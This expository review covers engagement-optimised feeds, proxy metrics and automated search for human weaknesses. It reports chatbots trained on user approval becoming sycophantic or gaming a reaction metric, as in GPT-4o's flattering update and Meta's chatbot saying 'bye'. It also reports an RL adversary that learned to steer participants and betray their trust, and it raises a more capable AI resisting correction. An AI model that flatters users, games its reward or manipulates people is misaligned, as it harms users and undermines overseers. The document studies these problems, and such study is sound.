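The susceptible users followed instructions that led them to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit a small group who rate answers this way, but it does not measure how many real people do.

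### Approval from real users

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from real users, who gave them to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra per 100,000 messages. Its tone became more cheerful, and its score for helpfulness fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training for hearts rewarded goodbyes. The goodbyes exploited a quirk of the measure more than a weakness in users. But hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more emotionally invested.

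OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI went by their response. No test before the release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account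 is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

Later research suggests that people do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was smaller in the other two collections, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in a project designed to study diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers also found that giving a chatbot a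 profile of its user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and for those in which a user's beliefs about reality had actually become distorted. It was much lower when the distortion had affected users' value judgements or actions. Training on such ratings could therefore discourage some kinds of harm while encouraging others.

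Meta's development of its character chatbots comes closest to the outer selection in Krueger's simulations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company repeatedly retrained the chatbots to be more engaging and compared new versions with old ones in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of active users' engagement. Trained raters supplied the main reward, and predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples. Such a test can favour a version that changes its users within the week, but engagement figures alone cannot show whether users changed.

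## How platforms correct their own measures

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update three days after finishing the release. Social media companies have also corrected misleading measures, though usually more slowly. They have a commercial reason to do so, because people who feel cheated by what they click on may complain, ignore the advertisements or leave, any of which can cost the company money. If this pressure is strong enough, even a company that cares only about profit will remove much of what its users regret.

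### From clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommender system was designed to get as many clicks as possible, and views surged. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, explains in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try several more videos, and the software counted every click as a success.

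On 15 March 2012 YouTube began ranking by watch time instead of views. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited, and they watched for longer. One creator who phoned to complain had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow described as misleading.

The change also suited YouTube's business, because longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. In 2012 YouTube said it took more watching as a sign of happier viewers and now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, session length can rise until the user gains nothing. Goodrow came to see part of this problem, and in a 2021 post for YouTube he admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

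YouTube's next correction was to start surveying some viewers about videos they had watched. It counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars out of five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts what they would have said, and staff check its predictions against survey answers kept out of its training. Arab News reported that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

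Measuring satisfaction can also mislead, because a viewer may be delighted by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human raters judge such material and trains software to copy their judgements. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

### Clickbait and engagement bait

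Facebook found a similar fault in clicks as a measure. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) reported a survey in which people, 80% of the time, preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article, although headlines that withheld this information got many clicks. Facebook responded by recording more behaviour. It began to check how soon people came back after following a link and how many of them then liked or discussed it.

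Facebook needed more than one correction. In 2015 it announced in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* that it would rank viral posts, such as hoaxes, lower if many people said they would rather see something else. By August 2016 the company was still receiving thousands of complaints a day about clickbait, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016), and it introduced a system to identify such headlines. Fortune (2016) noted that this closely resembled the 2014 change.

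Engagement bait, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!", targets the ranking formula itself. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, wrote that staff had categorized hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to detect it. Over the next year or so, Facebook extended the penalty from English to 22 more languages, then to comments, and then to the sound in videos. Such a model catches posts that ask for a reaction, but it is much harder to classify posts as bait when they draw comments by provoking an argument, such as BuzzFeed's list about white people.

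### Tests that last for months

Google had the same problem with ads on its search page. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them all, which the company calls ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this effect in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One group of users saw a changed set of ads for about three months while another saw the usual set. Both groups then saw the usual set, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what the first group had learned.

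To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the changed set to a newly chosen group of people each day, who had no time to get used to it. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

An invented example shows why a short test misleads. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 6% at first, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, following this curve:

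fall after t days = 8% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

After two weeks the fall is only 1.7%, and revenue is still 4% above where it started. The gain is gone after about 74 days, and revenue ends up 2.5% below its starting level. Because of these results, Google gave user satisfaction more weight in its advertising auction in 2011, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

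Feeds have produced similar reversals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected evidence from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Facebook removed some penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The experts on long-term effects agreed that such reversals are unusual.

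However, annoying users does not always cost a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the advertisements that some Facebook users would have seen, and those users spent only 6% more time there. Even with that extra time, users would see about 81% fewer advertisements in total, so Facebook has little reason to make such a cut. Google, by contrast, lost revenue directly when users didn't click on bad advertisements.

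### Signals other than engagement

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence that a platform can use besides engagement:

| Signal | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | A rater or a model marks a post as clickbait | Somebody must define quality |
| Survey about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few answers, which depend on the wording |
| Survey about the platform | How satisfied are you with your feed? | Ranking changes rarely move it enough to detect |
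| Return visits | Days on which a person opens the app | Slow, and hard to trace to any one post |
| User control | Muting a word or asking to see less | Few people use it |

Platforms can add a quality score or a predicted survey answer to the ranking formula, alongside predicted likes and comments. They mostly account for return visits later, through A/B tests, and would need many large, long tests to find the weights that bring the most people back.

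User controls give platforms useful information when people use them, as the audit of TikTok's "Not interested" button found, but on most platforms only a few percent of users do. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when the setting was on by default. Meta also found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being, which suggests that the public count was a small part of the problem.

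Surveys reach people who never change a setting, and because the platform picks recipients at random, heavy users do not dominate the answers. But answers are scarce, and one platform told the workshop that its predictions of them typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers brings people back. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) now provides some. Facebook asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that its older rules had identified as good matches were good matches according to viewers, and a model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by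 6.8% and total engagement also rose, by 5.2%. However, the model relies largely on the main system's predictions of behaviour, so it may be poor at distinguishing between viewers who behave alike but feel differently.

### Choosing the question

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three survey questions at Meta, which asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more like it. Without any survey answers, a model correctly predicted 78% of the time whether a person would come back the next day. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. The other two questions made no significant difference.

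The researchers then used predicted answers to the question about returning to adjust the ranking. Where s is a video's usual score and p the predicted chance that the viewer would say she was likely to return,

new score = s + α if p is above 0.76

new score = s − β(0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38

and the score stays the same in between. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with a score of 0.60 and a p of 0.18 drops to 0.50. One with a score of 0.48 and a p of 0.80 rises to 0.53 and overtakes it. In a two-week test, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

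These are real improvements, but the choice of question is a little worrying. "Worth your time" comes closest to asking for a considered judgement, and a company that selects questions by how well they predict whether users return the next day would drop it. A woman who opens the app every night and wishes she didn't could truthfully say she is very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

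### What a patient platform can learn

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, give a theoretical reason for optimism. In their model a platform shows a user two items at each visit, and she picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody on average. Niche items are worth −1 to nearly everybody and a great deal to a few fans. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person. Picking neither is worth zero. Each value also varies at random from item to item, and the user takes whatever is worth most to her at the time. If the two items have average values a and b,

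chance that she picks one = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

The chance is 84% with two popular items, and 76% with one popular and one niche item if the user isn't a fan. If fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement will therefore never show niche items, so it will never find out who the fans are.

The alternative is to start with one of each and switch to two popular items once the user's choices suggest that she is not a fan. This usually takes a single visit, because a fan almost always picks the niche item and anyone else does so only 9% of the time. The platform loses a little engagement once and can serve the fans well from then on. The outcome depends on δ, the weight it gives each visit relative to the one before:

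| δ | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can give users much more while giving up almost nothing itself. The gain is this large because fans are assumed to become keener in proportion as they become rarer, so they always add about 1 to the average utility per visit, which is otherwise 1.86. This hardly changes engagement, because a fan who gains 999 in utility goes from picking something 84% of the time to nearly always.

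Showing two items at once also reduces the engagement a platform loses by running the experiment. By the same formula, on an app that fills the screen with one video, a user who isn't a fan would accept a niche item 27% of the time, against 73% for a popular one. A very patient platform could still tolerate that loss.

The most important assumption is that people choose what they value most. In Anwar and colleagues' model, people also respond to temptation. Suppose the niche item is a betting video that a few people can't resist and later regret watching. The same procedure would identify those people as fans and keep showing them betting videos. Patience helps the platform learn what people choose, which makes things worse in this case. Anwar and colleagues suggest also learning from ratings, assuming that people rate more thoughtfully than they choose. They add that the best recommendation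 for a student putting off exam revision may be none.

### Changes that companies put off

A company may weaken a correction that reduces how often people use its platform. In 2020 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and demoted them. According to a New York Times report, *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, this reduced objectionable posts but also the number of times people opened Facebook. The results were good, according to an internal summary, "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Staff then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved that version. The early tests may have been too short to show whether sessions would have recovered.

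Looking further ahead would not have helped in a second case, which concerns privacy settings rather than ranking. A court brief quoted in After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* describes proposals at Meta to make teenagers' accounts private by default to protect them from strangers. The growth team predicted that this would "likely smash engagement", and Meta postponed the decision. When Meta reconsidered it a year later, the team estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. That was already a long-run figure, and it counted against the change.

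Opponents in a lawsuit chose these passages. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the full record would show a decade of real changes to protect teenagers. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) dates private defaults for new American users under 16 to 2021 and broader Teen Accounts to 2024. Meta has since agreed with state attorneys general to keep private defaults for teenagers. The delay in introducing private defaults shows that the company weighed this protection against lost use, and the agreement suggests that outside pressure can change the result.

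### Regret that never reaches the measure

A longer test corrects a measure only if people's regret eventually changes something the company counts. This happens with misleading thumbnails, poor advertisements and irrelevant notifications, because people learn to ignore them. It also happens with dull recommendations if a rival offers better ones.

A platform that measures retention counts people who return out of habit, even if they don't want to. It would also count the students who stayed on TikTok while wishing that nobody used it. Tracking departures can keep a platform from making its feed worthless to people, but the feed can still be much less valuable to them than it could be.

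Platforms could measure well-being directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures of it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If a change lowered the well-being of 1% of users by half a standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, too little for most experiments to detect, and few of those users might leave. To address this, YouTube researchers adjusted the recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average, in work that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

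## Automated search compared with hand-designed lures

On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether a search has found people's weaknesses or only their interests. A laboratory experiment can distinguish the two more clearly, because researchers choose the goal and can make the alternatives equally good. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained software to steer people towards behaviour the researchers had picked in advance, without giving it any theory of how people make mistakes.

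### An adversary trained on a model of people

The researchers first recorded how people behaved in an ordinary version of a task. They used the records to train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. A second program, the adversary, then used reinforcement learning to find which sequences of events best produced the behaviour the researchers wanted. It learned from the network's simulated choices because learning directly from people would have taken too long and needed too many of them. The adversary's reward covered the whole task, so it could give something up early to gain more later. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

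In one task, each person chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary placed a reward behind one square, both or neither. It had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the session, so neither square was better overall. Its objective was to get people to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time.

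Simulations show how the adversary probably did this. It rewarded the target repeatedly at first and less often later, and it put the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square. For instance, a simulated player who tried the other square and found nothing tended to go back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward behind the other square on that turn. Suppose a person picks the target 70 times, and the adversary places every reward on a turn when the person is 90% likely to pick the target. On average, the person finds 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. The target then seems to give a reward 32% of the time and the other square 8%.

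In another task, which tested attention, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which came up 35 times in 350. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end but kept them spread out, and people made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

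The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary could return any part of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made large repayments early, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the final round. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which confidence tricksters have long used. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to equalize the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap than random repayments did. The same method can therefore serve a benign goal, at least one as easy to measure as equal earnings.

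This is good evidence that an automated search can steer people without anyone first describing a weakness. But the weakness in the squares task was an ordinary one, since people saw only the rewards they collected and had good reason to prefer a square they had seen pay more often. The stakes were a few cents, and the game did not involve status or belonging.

### A rule designed by hand

A hand-designed rule can do about as well on this task as the learned adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, suspected that people are drawn to regularity for its own sake. They wrote a rule that rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until that person had committed to the target again. The 262 participants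 picked the target 69.8% of the time. The learned adversary's 70% came from a separate experiment with different people, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the search beat the hand-designed rule.

The steering cost people little money. Participants whose choices were most evenly divided collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference worth about three cents.

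The rule beat every other entry in an academic competition with 3,521 participants. However, the organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that designs based on quantitative models work best, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used a model called CATIE. These conflicting accounts probably cover different parts of the competition. An earlier version of the organisers' paper dealt with schedules fixed in advance, whereas the pattern rule reacted to each choice.

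### Images evolved to excite neurons

Tinbergen and Perdeck had to guess which features of a gull's head to vary. Neuroscientists looking for images that excite a visual neuron had a similar problem. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional method as a combination of intuition, earlier studies and luck. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, instead used the neuron's activity to guide the search.

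The search used a neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. It began with 40 random grey textures. A macaque looked at each for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded how strongly a neuron, or a small group of neurons, fired. The software kept the lists behind the ten best pictures and made 30 new lists by mixing and slightly altering existing ones, favouring those that had produced more firing. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, or about 7,500 pictures, in one to three hours.

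In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the pictures evoked reliably stronger neural responses as the search went on. Responses to the best evolved picture and the best natural one differed reliably in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture evoked the stronger response in 24 of these. For one neuron that normally responded to monkeys' faces and bodies, the search produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. For other neurons, it produced pictures that resembled nothing in particular. At one recording site, though, a few photographs of a masked and gowned staff member who visited the animals daily did slightly better than anything the search produced.

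The evolved pictures resemble supernormal stimuli because they exceed what the animal normally encounters. However, Ponce and colleagues measured the firing of neurons, not whether the monkeys wanted to keep looking, and a picture that strongly excites one neuron may not interest the animal.

### How the two kinds of lure differ

| | Hand-designed lure | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the weakness | A person, in advance. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suspected that people like patterns. | Nobody needs to. Dezfouli and colleagues supplied records of choices and a goal. |
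| How many options it tries | Few. The pattern rule had two versions. | Many. The search for one neuron's best picture could try about 7,500. |
| Whether it fits individuals | Usually not. Everyone taps the same heart. | Often. Each user gets a separately ranked feed. |
| How fast it adapts | Slowly. Instagram took about two years to decide how to offer hidden like counts. | Sometimes within minutes, as with ByteDance's Monolith. |
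| Whether anyone can say why it works | The designer has a theory, which may be wrong. | Often not. Duolingo gave no reason why "Time for" suited people learning Chinese. |

Most of these contrasts have exceptions. People wrote the whole pattern rule, yet it adapted to each participant's choices, and the adversary in the attention task treated everyone alike. An automated search is also only as fast as its feedback, so a search for whatever brings people back after a year would take years.

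Automated search and hand-designed lures differ least clearly in how well researchers can explain why they work. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had a theory, but they cannot say whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, felt more in control, or disliked the uncertainty of the other option. Researchers can also study what a search has found. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks of only four units to people's choices, and found that the adversary in the task with two squares had changed how people responded to unrewarded choices but not to rewarded ones. This fits the adversary's tactic of hiding rewards. They could also partly predict each person's susceptibility from their earlier behaviour.

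Neurons have been harder to explain. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If one neuron's preferences are this hard to name, a ranking model's learned numbers may not match any named weakness either.

Platforms combine hand design with automated search. People design the interface, sometimes starting from a known bias, as Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes. Tests then determine which version stays, and the ranking model selects the content that appears in it. Even a single like count combines the two methods, since someone chose to display the number without choosing how large it would be.

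### What people chose, according to the lawsuits

Several American court rulings in 2026 concerned design choices made by people. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that in August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health.

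Later that month Meta settled with 47 states, about a week into a trial in Oakland. Lecher (2026), in *Meta to pay $17 billion*, explains that the company will pay more than $12 billion, rising to $17 billion over ten years if other social media companies settle related claims. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. According to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta agreed to these changes for children, among others:

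- limits on like counts and other features that invite social comparison
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- a hard cap on daily use, and pauses
- age checks, stronger parental controls, and controls on content about eating disorders, self-harm and bullying

Most of these terms concern the interface. The content controls restrict what the ranking can show, but none of the reported terms changes what the ranking model is trained to increase. Limiting like counts may do little by itself, since hiding them made little difference in Meta's research. The daily cap is stricter than any limit in the screen-time experiments, where adults set their own.

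The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri had begun to defend Meta's record when the settlement ended the trial, so the jury never decided whose account was right. If Béjar is right, people at Meta chose frequent and prolonged use as the objective, but they may not have known in advance which weaknesses a search for it would find.

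The lawsuits also give a slightly lopsided picture, because American law encourages plaintiffs to focus on design. Section 230 largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around the statute by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. He argues that this approach threatens every site that hosts what its users write.

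Masnick also disputes the science, citing Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority. There is no clear diagnostic test, many studies rely on self-reports, and many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they had an earlier problem. She adds that applying the word to average use weakens the case for holding platforms responsible.

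Nesi's position is compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, because she accepts that some people are badly affected and a jury decides whether a company harmed one person. Her position is harder to reconcile with claims that the products addict children in general. Neither a verdict nor a settlement can resolve that scientific dispute. A jury hears evidence selected by opposing sides, and a company may settle because a trial is risky, whatever its staff believe about the harm.

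### From engagement to exploitation

High engagement alone does not show that a feed exploits anyone. People have good reasons to read about their own towns and look at posts about their friends' children. The Twitter users in Milli's audit slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected.

The evolutionary part of the claim has a larger gap because no published study has matched the features inside a ranking model to drives for novelty, status or belonging. Such a study could follow the experiment on neurons, in which Ponce and colleagues used their evolved pictures to predict which unfamiliar photographs would excite a neuron. The photographs most similar to the evolved pictures did excite it more than the others. A researcher with access to a feed could look for a learned feature that seems to track status, use it to predict how people will respond to new posts, and check whether it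 predicts equally well when the posts have the same topic and quality but differ in signs of status. Even if the predictions were accurate, the researcher would not know whether people inherited the response or learned it.

A feed's search is also weaker than the laboratory searches in several ways. Ponce and colleagues could generate almost any picture, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. Creators add new posts through their own trial and error, and cheap generated video could add many more. The adversary controlled every reward in its game, but a feed's users also respond to other apps and to events offline, such as a bus arriving or bedtime, which adds noise to the feed's records. Most ranking models score posts only by the next response, while the adversary planned across a whole session.

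A search can also find quirks in its model of people that real people do not share. The adversary steered its simulated players to the target 76.4% of the time, but real participants only 70%. The gap can be much wider in vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes computed to fool software affect people too, but far less. Platforms have an advantage because they can retrain on real responses from hundreds of millions of people a day, while Dezfouli and colleagues did not have such feedback when training their adversary.

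### Feeds in arguments about AI risk

Some writers on the risks of AI treat feeds as an early warning. In a March 2023 New York Times essay, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin called social media humanity's first contact with AI and said that humanity lost. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses feeds to argue that software that is not very intelligent can still do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen objective.

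The argument is that any software pursuing a proxy will produce a gap like the one between engagement and welfare, because people find it hard to specify what they want, and that the gap will widen as the software gets better at raising the proxy. This is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), arguing that machine learning will make society much better at pursuing what it can measure than what it cannot.

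Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the argument a mathematical form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the things a person values compete for limited resources, and the software's objective leaves some of them out, so the software keeps moving resources away from those. Under certain conditions, pursuing the objective without limit makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Time spent on a feed similarly competes with sleep and seeing friends, which the ranking formula does not count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeatedly updating the objective can leave the person better off. YouTube did roughly this when it moved from clicks to watch time and then to surveys.

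Feeds partly succeeded from their owners' point of view, because engagement sold advertisements. To that extent, the problem was a conflict of interest between companies and users, which calls for law or competition more than for better software. But relying on a proxy can also defeat a company's own aims. Google's short tests favoured advertisements that lost it money in the long run, and in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that wants only to help its users still fails to do so.

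Another reply is that companies have corrected feeds without any catastrophe. Staff noticed clickbait, changed the measure and saw clickbait decline. People who worry about AI answer that feeds are an easy case, since a ranking model cannot resist a change to its weights and a more capable system might. That may be true, but feeds provide no evidence for it. They do show that the people in charge can obstruct corrections. Facebook, for example, weakened a change that had reduced harmful posts, because the change also reduced visits.

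Critics can also object that the analogy assumes harm. Experiments have found that ranking had small or undetectable effects on most people's attitudes, which falls well short of showing that social media was a contest humanity lost. There is also little evidence that feeds have learned to change their users over months, the behaviour Russell fears most.

The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues is better evidence than feeds are that an automated system can plan ahead and steer real people with tactics nobody taught it. But it did this in a short game where it fully controlled the rewards and had an explicit instruction to steer, which a feed's objective does not contain.
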